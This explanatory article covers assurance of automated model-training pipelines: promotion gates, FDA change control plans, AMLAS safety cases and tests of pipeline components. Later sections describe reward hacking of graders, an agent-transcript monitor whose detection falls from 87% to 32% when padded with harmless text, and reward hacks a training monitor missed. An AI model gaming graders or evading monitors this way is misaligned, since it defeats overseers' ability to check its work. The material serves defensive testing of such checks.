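# Assuring Automated Model-Training Pipelines: Process Validation and Promotion Gates

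## What a training pipeline is and why its process is checked

A training pipeline is the chain of steps that collects data, trains a machine-learning model, evaluates the model and releases it. Software usually runs the whole chain. App stores, fraud detectors and network monitors get new models this way, some daily. The developers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) run slower and far more expensive versions of the same process. A test report on one model is out of date once the next model replaces it. Process-level validation therefore seeks evidence that the pipeline reliably produces acceptable models and that it stops unacceptable ones before anyone relies on them.

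### From new data to a released model

In an invented example, a clinic takes messages from patients through a web form, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) flags the urgent ones so that a nurse sees them first. The clinic's pipeline retrains the classifier every week, producing 52 new models a year. The current model correctly classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 messages (90%) in a gold set, a fixed collection of test items whose correct answers people have established independently of the models under test. Clinicians don't have time to label everything else, so a language model supplies some of the weekly training labels and scores some of the additional tests. The language model and the classifier share lineage (the record of which data, code and earlier models went into a model) because one earlier model appears in both records.

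Google Cloud's quality guidelines for machine learning describe the usual sequence, in which a run starts on a schedule or when a trigger fires, for example when new labelled data arrives. The trigger can also be a statistical alarm that the incoming data has changed. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) points out, for detectors of network attacks, that such an alarm measures change in the data, not whether a retrained model would do better. A pipeline that installs a new model after every alarm will therefore install some that don't help.

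The software then compares the new data with a schema, which lists the fields the data should contain, their types and their plausible ranges. Google Cloud's guidelines mention an upstream system that switches from dollars to yen, so that every value is still a valid number but means something else. At the clinic, the equivalent would be a form that starts sending ages in months. The software splits the data that passes this check into a training portion and a test portion, which the model must not see. It transforms the data into the form the model needs only after the split, because an average computed over both portions, for example, would leak information about the test items into training.

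Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers fit the training portion of the data. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's in-house platform for training pipelines and its use in the Google Play app store, where training from scratch on hundreds of billions of examples could take several days. The store's engineers instead copied some parameters from the previous model into the new one and trained from there, which is called warm-starting. This saves a lot of time, but it can also carry a defect from one model to the next.

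Labelled examples are enough for the clinic's classifier. Large language models usually get a further kind of training, reinforcement learning with a grader, because many of their tasks have no single correct answer to copy. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the grader, which is a program or another model, scores each one. For computer code the grader might run a set of tests; for a letter to a patient it might be a model that compares the letter with written criteria. The training algorithm then shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and repeats this over a great many prompts. In symbols, training pushes up

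$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $r(x,y)$ the grader's score. What the developer wanted appears nowhere in that expression except through $r$. If the grader gives full marks to a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results, training makes such programs more common. A judge, by contrast, is a model that scores outputs during evaluation: its mistakes affect which model gets released, while a grader's mistakes go into the model itself.

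Training produces a candidate, a new model that the pipeline proposes for release. The candidate would replace the incumbent, the model now in use. (Engineers also call them the challenger and the champion.) Evaluation scores both models on the same test items and checks operational limits, such as a response within 200 milliseconds. Promotion moves the candidate to the next stage, such as internal use or public release, and the promotion gate is the check that allows or blocks the move. In *The ML Test Score*, a checklist from Google, Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) call for an automated system that must "either bless the model or veto it". If the candidate passes, the software typically gives it a small share of live traffic (a canary release) and then more. In TFX, a vetoed candidate goes no further and the product team gets an alert.

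Once a model is live, monitoring software logs a sample of requests and predictions and compares them with the training data. Problems found at this stage don't always call for retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) singles out the case in which the inputs themselves are corrupt. A new model would then learn from bad data, and a good score on that data wouldn't show that the model works, so the conservative response is to go back to the last model known to work. In ordinary weeks, the new data accumulates until the next run. At the clinic, this week's training data includes how the nurses handled last week's flagged messages, so each classifier influences the data used to train the next one.

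### Outputs, models and the process

A reviewer can check individual outputs, one model, or the process that makes the models. Doing one of these checks well doesn't remove the need for the others.

Suppose an update to the clinic's web form sends the classifier the subject line of each message instead of the text. The classifier has not changed, it would still score 90% on its tests, and nothing went wrong in its training. Only a person or program monitoring live inputs and outputs would notice that "hello" and "quick question" now arrive in place of symptoms. Google Cloud describes the same fault in a recommendation model that should receive a product code but starts to receive the product name. Training-serving skew is the general term for a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use.

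Checking a model means measuring its behaviour over many cases, and an average over those cases can hide a serious failure in one group. Breck and colleagues give the example of global accuracy that improves by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by 50%. The same thing could easily happen at the clinic. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 gold messages are in Portuguese and the incumbent gets 36 of them right. A candidate gets only 18 of them right but gains 38 correct answers among the other 1,960 messages. Its total is then 1,820, compared with the incumbent's 1,800, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. No single misread message would reveal the problem, because a model with 90% accuracy misreads many messages. The loss shows up when somebody breaks the score down by language. It can happen even if every step of the pipeline worked correctly, although Breck and colleagues say that lost or late training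 data is often the cause.

Some faults affect the test as well as the model, so the process itself must be checked. Baylor and colleagues describe training data that accidentally includes the label, the answer the model is supposed to predict. The resulting model passes validation but does badly in production, where the label doesn't exist yet. At the clinic, the export of old messages might contain the time at which a nurse phoned the patient back. Nurses phone back within minutes only when a message is urgent, so this field reveals the answer. If the test messages come from the same export, they contain the field too, and the candidate model scores very well. Monitoring would detect the problem only after some patients had waited too long. To catch it before release, somebody has to examine how the pipeline assembles its data.

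Google Play had a real problem of this kind. Its engineers compared one day's live logs with the same day's training data and found a few features (input fields) that were always present in training but always missing from the logs. Removing the mismatch raised the app install rate on the store's main landing page by 2% in a controlled experiment. The figure is Google's own, but the method is good. The engineers found the fault by comparing two parts of the pipeline, not by scoring a model.

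Repetition is another reason to look past the single model. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle), treats a gate as a decision from a limited sample, and defines it as statistically sound at level $\delta$ if

$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{unacceptable}] \le \delta.$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and 10 of the clinic's 52 candidates in a year are unacceptable. If the gate passes unacceptable models at this maximum rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one during the year is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A risk that seems tolerable for one model may therefore be too high for the pipeline. Independence is doubtful, because the gate uses the same test items every week, and a kind of fault that those items miss can get through repeatedly.

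### Origins in drug manufacture and at Google

Drug makers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning engineers did. The US Food and Drug Administration published a guideline on validating manufacturing processes in 1987 and replaced it in 2011. The replacement, *Process Validation*, starts from the principle that quality has to come from the design and control of each step, because inspecting and testing the finished product is not enough to assure it. It defines process validation as the collection and evaluation of data that establishes "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". The document is advisory, but US law requires drug makers to validate their processes.

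The guidance divides the work into three stages:

- **Process design.** The manufacturer works out the commercial process from what it learned in development, including where variation comes from and how to control it.
- **Process qualification.** The manufacturer shows that the equipment works, then makes commercial-scale batches under normal conditions with the usual staff. A written protocol fixes the tests and the acceptance criteria beforehand, and sampling is heavier than in routine production.
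- **Continued process verification.** For as long as production lasts, the manufacturer collects and analyses data to detect unplanned departures from the process as designed.

Most of this applies fairly easily to model training. A developer can write the acceptance criteria before seeing results, gather evidence from many runs, continue monitoring after release, and review the process when part of it changes.

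The goal of sameness doesn't carry over from drug manufacturing to model training. The FDA names consistency between batches as a goal, and a tablet that differs from last month's is defective. A classifier identical to last week's would mean that the week's training had achieved nothing. A pipeline is supposed to produce a different model each time, so its operators must decide which differences are alarming. Baylor and colleagues found this hard in practice. Tight thresholds produced so many alerts that teams began to ignore them, while loose ones could miss real faults. Most of the bugs they knew of caused dramatic changes that loose thresholds would catch, but they concede that subtler bugs may have escaped their notice. Alenezi's formal treatment suggests replacing sameness with an acceptance region, which is a set of measures with a threshold for each. Every released system must fall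 inside the region, however much it differs from the last. The region itself has to change as conditions do, so a developer must settle in advance which changes count as routine.

The measuring instruments differ too. The FDA wants accurate and precise methods for testing the product, and a drug factory doesn't normally make its test equipment from the drug it produces. The invented clinic comes close to doing this when it uses a language model to help score a classifier of the same lineage.

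Google's engineers brought much of this discipline to machine learning in 2017, apparently drawing on software practice rather than pharmacy. Their platform, TFX, combined data validation, training, model validation and serving, and checked each new model against a fixed quality threshold and a baseline, such as the production model, before release. Baylor and colleagues report that no product team asked for the validation feature and few switched it on at first, partly because a failed check could leave them serving an old model. Teams became eager to use it after a production failure that validation would have prevented.

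In *The ML Test Score*, Breck and colleagues give teams a way to grade themselves using 28 tests, with seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with seven points in each of three groups and one point in monitoring scores one. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no single test was in use at more than 80% of them. The test for training-serving skew was among the least used, although such skew had caused production problems across many teams.

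### How automated development has become

Recent designs leave fewer steps to people. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document classifier that builds its training data from its own traffic. A candidate model must not perform worse than the current model on any class the operator has listed as critical, and must maintain its score on a frozen test set that is never used in training. This is probably the published design most similar to the clinic. Oddly, if the operator has listed no critical classes, that part of the gate passes every successful training run by default.

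*TRACER* (2026) describes a pipeline that goes further and needs no hand labeling. A language model, the teacher, answers every request on the first day, and its answers become the training labels for a cheaper classifier. The classifier gradually takes over the requests it can handle with confidence and passes the rest back to the teacher, which produces more labels. A candidate classifier goes live only if it agrees with the teacher often enough on requests held back from training and can handle at least 5% of the traffic. If none qualifies, the teacher continues to answer every request. This rule is cautious if the teacher is reliable, but if the teacher misreads some kind of message, a classifier that copies the mistake will pass.

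For the largest models, the best-known figures on automation are reported by the developers themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Fortune (2026) adds the claim that Anthropic's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The figures cover the company's code in general and don't show who decides whether a model is fit for release. Model-written code also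 makes lineage longer, because an earlier model that wrote part of the training code can influence its successor through that code as well as through labels and scores.

Evidence about pipeline checks is still limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, audit trails, release gates and similar mechanisms. Many of the studies propose an architecture or a prototype, but fewer test one in realistic production or over a long period. The selection of studies is somewhat uncertain, because the two people screening full texts agreed only weakly at first on which ones belonged (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

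## Stating what is assured and which changes are allowed in advance

Evidence about a pipeline needs a definite claim to support. "Our pipeline produces good classifiers" won't do, because nobody could name a result that would prove it wrong. The engineers at the invented clinic might write this instead:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, version 3 of the pipeline has at most a 5% chance of releasing any classifier that flags fewer than 90% of urgent messages. The claim covers messages that adult patients of this clinic send through the current web form, provided a nurse reads the unflagged messages by the end of the day. It lapses if the form, the patient group, the base model or the source of labels changes.

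(The base model is the general-purpose text model from which each week's training starts.)

The claim covers every release over six months, so this week's test score can't establish it. It also covers only one use, putting messages in order for a nurse, and would not extend to a classifier that sent patients advice. The harm is an urgent message waiting for hours, so the claim is based on the share of urgent messages flagged rather than overall accuracy. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 gold messages are urgent. A classifier that flagged nothing would be right about the other 1,600 and score 80%, but it would miss every urgent message. The incumbent flags 372 of the 400, or 93%.

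Writing the claim down also shows what it leaves out, such as a separate minimum for messages in Portuguese. If only 8 of the 400 urgent messages are in Portuguese, the clinic needs more of them to test such a minimum before it can promise those patients anything. The end date is a judgement call, but the claim needs one because illnesses, medicines and patients' habits change, and the gold set gradually becomes less like the messages that arrive.

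The 5% is harder to support than it looks. The pipeline releases up to 26 classifiers in six months. If $p$ is the chance of a bad release in any one week, and the weeks are independent, the claim requires

$$1 - (1-p)^{26} \le 0.05,$$

which makes $p$ about 0.2%. Half a year without a bad release wouldn't show this. Even a pipeline with a 10% chance of a bad release each week would get through 26 clean weeks about 6% of the time. The clinic has to combine several kinds of evidence, and it has to explain how they fit together.

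### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

Safety engineers call the combination of a claim, an argument and evidence a safety case. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe when people use it for one stated purpose in one stated setting. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it.

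The argument is easy to skip. The clinic's argument could derive the 0.2% from two smaller claims, that at most one candidate in 20 is unacceptable and that the promotion gate passes at most 4% of the unacceptable ones (0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002). Records of past runs could support the first claim, and trials with deliberately bad candidates could support the second. A critic can then challenge a particular step, and an obvious one is the assumption that the weeks are independent.

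Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York divide the work into six stages. Each stage ends when the team fills in a template for one part of the argument.

1. **Safety assurance scoping.** The team starts from the hazards of the whole system and works out which safety requirements fall on the machine-learning component. People count as part of the system. A nurse who reads the unflagged messages later in the day lightens the burden on the classifier, but Hawkins and colleagues also tell teams to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A nurse may skim whatever the classifier left unflagged.
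2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns each requirement into something that it can measure in a model, and checks that nothing got lost in translation. "Urgent messages reach a nurse first" becomes "the classifier flags at least 90% of urgent messages".
3. **Data management.** The team specifies what the data must contain, produces it and validates it. At the clinic, this is where somebody should notice the shortage of Portuguese messages.
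4. **Model learning.** The team creates a model and tests it during development.
5. **Model verification.** The team checks the finished model against the safety requirements. A failure can send it back to the data, or even to the requirements.
6. **Model deployment.** The team installs the model in the wider system and tests the two together. A web form that passes on only the subject line of each message would show up here.

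The top claim in an AMLAS case is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Hawkins and colleagues state explicitly that this claim assumes the wider safety process chose the right requirements. Support for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. A team can therefore write a sound case for its classifier even if the hazard analysis overlooked something.

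AMLAS suits the clinic reasonably well because it focuses on offline supervised learning, especially classification. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may also benefit, mainly from the parts on requirements and data. The harder problem is that an AMLAS case describes one component, which the clinic replaces every week, so Stages 3 to 5 would produce new evidence 52 times a year.

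Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), argues that safety cases built by hand can't keep up with changes and proposes that software rebuild the case after each one. Every piece of evidence becomes a small record containing a property, a metric, a value, the test conditions and a digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of the model or dataset it describes. Rules specify how these records carry over from one pipeline step to the next. For example, if a dataset has passed a check for personal information, the trained model doesn't inherit the pass, because it may have memorised individual entries. The software has to replace the yes-or-no result with a measured score for resistance to memorisation. A deployment policy takes the finished set of records and returns go or no-go.

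This would save a lot of clerical work, but the rules themselves must be justified. In Zhao's example of a conservative rule, the robustness score for two models that vote together is the lower of their individual scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 yield 0.6. If the models fail on different inputs and a split vote counts as an error, the pair could be right on only 40% of inputs. Software that applied this rule every week would repeat the mistake each time. A person still has to review the argument. The sensible time to do that is when something in it changes, which requires deciding in advance which changes matter.

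### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

US medical device regulation has the most developed approach to approving changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again, which is awkward for software that improves through retraining. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer's original application describes future changes and how it will test them. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022.

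The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it covers all three routes by which AI medical devices reach the market. The agency's summary lists the same three parts of a plan as the December 2024 version of the guidance, which explains each at length.

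The first part, the **description of modifications**, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. A typical example is retraining on new data from the same intended patients, with the same type and range of input. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether all devices will get the same update, and whether software or a person will install it. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set explicit boundaries on what the software may change.

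The second part, the **modification protocol**, contains the methods, under four headings:

- *Data management* covers how the manufacturer will collect, label and store new data, and how it will keep test data away from the people and software that develop the model. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. If the manufacturer plans to use the same test data repeatedly, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about it.
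- *Retraining* covers which parts of the model may change and what sets off a run, such as a certain quantity of new data or a drift in the inputs.
- *Performance evaluation* covers the metrics, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The manufacturer compares the modified device with the last version and also with the original one, which guards against a long series of small losses. If the device fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.
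- *Update procedures* cover how the change reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them, how it will monitor the device afterwards and, where this applies, how it would go back to an earlier version.

In its appendix on performance evaluation, the FDA asks whether errors in an imperfect reference standard (the answers that the manufacturer treats as correct) are independent of the device's errors. This matters for the clinic because if its language model and its classifier misread the same messages, the measured accuracy will be too high.

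The third part, the **impact assessment**, describes the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, their combined effect, and why the tests in the protocol are enough to control the risks. The combined effect matters because two changes that are harmless separately can interact. For example, a classifier might work on shorter messages and on a new age group, but not on short messages from that age group.

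The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application, but is not required to make them. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and selling it across state lines is illegal.

At least one manufacturer has updated a device this way. Fibresolve is software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and the FDA authorised it together with a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy patients it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both training and test sets, and performance in subgroups could fall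 below the previous version's by no more than a set margin. Fibresolve is a locked model, which stays the same between deliberate updates, so this example offers little evidence about weekly retraining.

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, which also found that most manufacturers don't use the plans.

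### Predetermined changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a shorter rule with a similar purpose. Providers of high-risk AI systems must put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

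The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes substantial modifications as changes of intended purpose or changes that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. It describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Neither passage makes clear whether continued learning includes a pipeline like the clinic's, which trains a separate model each week and swaps it in. The FDA avoids this question by covering both automatic and manual updates. Much depends on the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23). In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of early adopters calls that definition vague, though the group is mainly concerned with general-purpose models. A cautious provider would describe its retraining in the technical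 documentation either way.

Providers have some time to do so. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### A change plan for the clinic

The clinic can borrow the FDA's format whether or not any law requires it to. A short version might look like this:

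- **Permitted change.** Every Monday, the software may retrain the classifier on the past 12 months of messages from this clinic's current web form. It starts from the same base model each time, and the only outputs are "urgent" and "not urgent".
- **Data.** Nurses label a random sample of messages, and one named version of the language model labels the rest. All of a patient's messages go into either the training portion or the test portion. The gold set stays out of training.
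- **Evaluation.** The candidate takes the gold-set test, and the software compares it with the incumbent and with the classifier in use on 1 January 2027. It must clear 90% on urgent messages by a margin, fixed beforehand, that allows for chance. If it fails, the software logs the result and the incumbent stays.
- **Release and monitoring.** Nurses get a notice of each new version. A clinician carefully rereads 50 unflagged messages a week, and an engineer can restore the previous version at any time.
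- **Impact.** Retraining should help the classifier keep up with new illnesses and medicines. The main risk is that nurses pay less attention to unflagged messages, label some urgent ones as routine and so teach the next classifier to miss them.
- **Limits.** Any other change to the data, the labels, the base model or the use requires a new validation before release.

The engineers can now sort proposed changes without arguing about each one from scratch:

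| Proposed change | Allowed under the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newer messages from the same clinic | Yes | The patients, the form and the method of labelling stay the same. |
| Messages from a second clinic | No | Its patients may describe symptoms differently, and the gold set contains none of their messages. |
| A new base model | No | The classifier could start to make different kinds of mistakes, and it might share more of them with the language model that labels its data. |
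| A new source of labels | No | It changes what the classifier learns to treat as urgent. If it also supplies test labels, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. |

The hypothetical cases in the FDA's 2024 text have similar outcomes. In one, a manufacturer of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application. A manufacturer that wants to use data from patients outside the intended population also needs one.

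A better plan could allow more of these changes. The FDA also describes skin-lesion software whose plan permits new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The clinic's plan could likewise permit a second site that uses the same form, serves a similar range of patients and has supplied its own gold messages. It could also name a particular replacement for the base model, explain the reason and specify the extra tests. Permitting "any newer base model" would be too broad, because nobody can assess the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet. Even the first row of the table depends on the details. If the clinic redesigns its form, next week's messages will be newer data from the same clinic but no longer the same kind of input.

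### Failures that nobody foresaw

A plan lists only the changes and risks its writers thought of, so it may omit the worst failure. The usual reply is that they don't need to predict that failure if any change outside the stated limits triggers fresh validation. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, for example, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. The plan's writers didn't need to foresee this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions and the manufacturer therefore has to apply again before it can advertise the ability.

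That manufacturer had noticed the new ability and wanted to sell it. Nobody has the same reason to look for unexpected harm. Suppose the clinic's patients start using chatbots to write their messages, which become longer, calmer and more polite, and the classifier begins to miss twice as many urgent ones. The form, the patients, the base model and the source of labels are unchanged, so nothing triggers a new validation, and the classifier still scores about 93% on the older gold messages. The clinician's weekly sample is the best chance of catching the problem. But if live messages resembled the gold set in other respects, 50 unflagged messages would contain about two missed urgent ones on average, up from one, and it would take weeks to distinguish that increase from chance.

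Under the FDA's scheme, the manufacturer makes the first decision about whether a change falls inside the limits. Fresh validation takes time and money, so the manufacturer has an incentive to interpret the limits broadly. If the supplier of the clinic's language model releases an update, a busy engineer could easily treat the new version as the same source of labels. The plan names an exact version for this reason, but that only helps if the supplier announces its updates.

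Fresh validation can still miss problems if it uses the old tests. If the clinic noticed the chatbot messages and revalidated with the existing gold set, it would get the same reassuring score. Blocking the next candidate also wouldn't fix the deployed model, which would keep misclassifying the new messages until somebody replaced it or returned the sorting to the nurses.

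## Testing the pipeline itself

The clinic's safety argument depends on its gate passing at most 4% of unacceptable classifiers. Ordinary weekly runs can't support that figure, because nobody knows for certain whether each candidate was acceptable. Engineers therefore run the pipeline on data, models and faults they have created, so that they know beforehand what should happen. Testing in pipeline order makes sense because bad data can make every later result misleading.

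### Data

The schema check would reject a record that gives a patient's age as 400. It would accept a subject line in place of a message, because both are text, unless the schema also sets a plausible range for length. Engineers can test the check with a small file that should set off three alerts, because one row lacks a field, another has a value of the wrong type and a third has an implausible value.

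A duplicate check finds test items that have got into the training data. Suppose patients often resend messages, and 160 of the 400 urgent gold messages also appear in the training portion. A classifier that flags only 88% of unfamiliar urgent messages would flag about 211 of the other 240, plus all 160 copies because it has memorised them. It would score 371 out of 400, almost matching the incumbent's 372, despite falling below the clinic's 90% minimum on new messages. Comparing digests finds only exact copies. Correcting one typo in a resent message changes its digest, so software also has to look for long runs of shared words.

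A shift check compares this week's data with an earlier period. If the clinic gets 1,000 messages a week and the pipeline normally labels 20% of them urgent, chance alone moves that share by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard deviation). A drop to 14% is far outside that range. The cause might be a broken export, a new nurse with a stricter idea of urgency, or a quiet week, and a person has to find out which. With millions of records, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so a large pipeline should base its alerts on the size of the change.

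The clinic can find differences between training and live inputs by comparing live logs with training data, as Google Play did. Its engineers would save the classifier's input for a few hundred live messages, run the same messages through the code that prepares training data, and compare the two versions. This would expose the subject-line fault on the first message. It would also find smaller mismatches, such as line breaks that the live form keeps but the export removes.

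### Training code

In a known-answer run, engineers train a model on artificial data labeled by a rule they chose. The clinic's engineers could generate 1,000 messages and label as urgent exactly those that contain the word "blue". A classifier trained on these should be nearly perfect on new artificial messages labeled by the same rule. If it isn't, the code may be pairing messages with the wrong labels or failing to update the parameters.

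Engineers can check for leaks with two variations. In the first, they shuffle all the labels at random before the split, so that nothing in a message predicts its label. The classifier should then do no better than chance on the test portion, and a good score would mean that test items had reached the training code. In the second, they keep the real labels but blank out the message text, leaving the classifier only the remaining fields. A high score would then point to a field that reveals the answer, such as the time a nurse phoned the patient back.

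Engineers can repeat a training run to measure how much its result depends on chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed, data and code should give nearly the same classifier. If they don't, something the engineers haven't recorded is varying. Runs with different seeds show how much results normally vary. Suppose five of them, on identical data, flag 372, 366, 375, 369 and 373 of the 400 urgent gold messages. The standard deviation is about 3.5 messages, so a candidate that beats the incumbent by three messages may have done so because of its seed. Engineers who train five candidates and submit the best one are therefore choosing partly by chance.

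Repeating a full training run is rarely practical for a frontier language model, but engineers can still test its graders with few resources. Graders are part of an environment, which combines a task with the program that runs it and scores the result. Engineers can submit an empty answer, a correct answer in an unusual format and a wrong answer confidently presented as correct. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check of environments before training. The check looks for reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) and for mismatches between a prompt and what the grader rewards. It led to many fixes, but Anthropic has not measured how many faults it misses and knows that some bad environments got through.

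### Evaluation code

Engineers should test evaluation code on models whose scores they already know. The simplest is a dummy that always answers "not urgent", which should score 80% overall and flag none of the 400 urgent messages. Another reads its answers from the gold file and should score 100%. Engineers should also keep an old classifier and its past answers, and check that the software reproduces its old score exactly. These three runs would catch swapped classes, misaligned rows and a wrong version of the gold file.

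Some pipeline faults appear only when a model malfunctions. Suppose a candidate is tested on 400 urgent messages, times out on 40, and flags 345 of the other 360. If the code silently drops the timeouts, it reports 345 out of 360, or 96%. The correct figure is 345 out of 400, or 86%, which is below the minimum. A dummy model built to time out on 40 known messages would show how the code counts timeouts.

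The last model is deliberately broken. Engineers can make it by reversing the incumbent's answer on 50 of the urgent messages it normally flags. The software should then count 322 out of 400 (80.5%), and the gate should reject the model. If the software reports the usual 93%, it may be reading a stale result. If the count is right but the gate approves the model, that would point to a fault in the gate. None of this shows that the gold answers are right.

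### Changes that should not matter

In a metamorphic test, an engineer changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct result, often no effect at all, and checks whether the actual result is affected in the same way. The test doesn't need labels, so the clinic's engineers could use it without knowing which messages are urgent. They could take 500 messages, replace each patient's name with another and run the classifier again. If 15 verdicts change, the classifier is using names.

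The same method works on the rest of the pipeline. Reordering the rows of the gold file shouldn't change a score. If a judge compares two models, swapping the labels "candidate" and "incumbent" shouldn't change which model wins. The method's main weakness is that it misses consistent errors. For example, a classifier that labels every message "routine" would pass a test that changes only the patient's name.

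Anthropic reports a result that fits this description, though it doesn't use the term. The company uses a language model to monitor transcripts of its AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. On 20 difficult transcripts, with three runs each, the current monitor flagged 87% of the attempts at misbehaviour. Adding 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless text at the start, which didn't change what the agent had done, lowered this to 63%, and adding another 200,000 at the end lowered it to 32%. Anthropic notes that padding both ends is less like its actual setup, in which the monitor runs many times over a long transcript.

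A second test from the same report examined the chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. It should have done worse if it had been hiding information in its exact choice of words, though the result covers only mathematics.

### Planted defects

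Each test so far examines one part of the pipeline. A planted-defect test puts a known fault into a trial run of the whole pipeline and records whether anything stops it. Engineers must disconnect the final release step first, so that a bad classifier can't reach patients if the checks fail. At the clinic, the faults might include these:

| Planted defect | Check that should stop it |
|---|---|
| Ages exported in months | Schema check |
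| 50 gold messages copied into the training data | Duplicate check |
| A live form that sends only the subject line | Comparison of live and training inputs |
| Labels shifted down by one row | Gold-set test |
| The incumbent with 50 of its correct urgent flags reversed | Promotion gate |

The record should show which check caught each planted defect. If the duplicate check misses the copied messages but the gate blocks the candidate for another reason, patients are safe that week, but the duplicate check is still broken. The engineers also need some trial runs without defects, because a pipeline that blocks everything would also stop every planted defect.

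Suppose they plant 30 defects, one per run, and the pipeline stops all 30. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the pipeline misses a share $q$ of defects, and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 catches in a row is $(1-q)^{30}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer. If the pipeline had missed one defect of the 30, the limit would be about 15%. To support the 4% in the clinic's safety argument, the pipeline would need to catch 74 defects out of 74, or at least 116 out of 117.

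Even then, the calculation is valid only if the planted defects are a fair sample of the ones that occur. Thirty versions of the same spreadsheet error are closer to one trial than to 30. Engineers also tend to plant defects they have thought of, and they have probably already written checks for those. It helps to take some defects from the incident log and have someone who didn't write the checks choose the rest.

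Anthropic ran a planted-defect test on a key component of its training monitor, which reads samples of the model's work during reinforcement learning and looks for bad behaviour. The component detected about 90% of the planted reward hacks often enough to raise a severe alert. In some of the misses, the model completed only the part of the task that the grader would score, and in one it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

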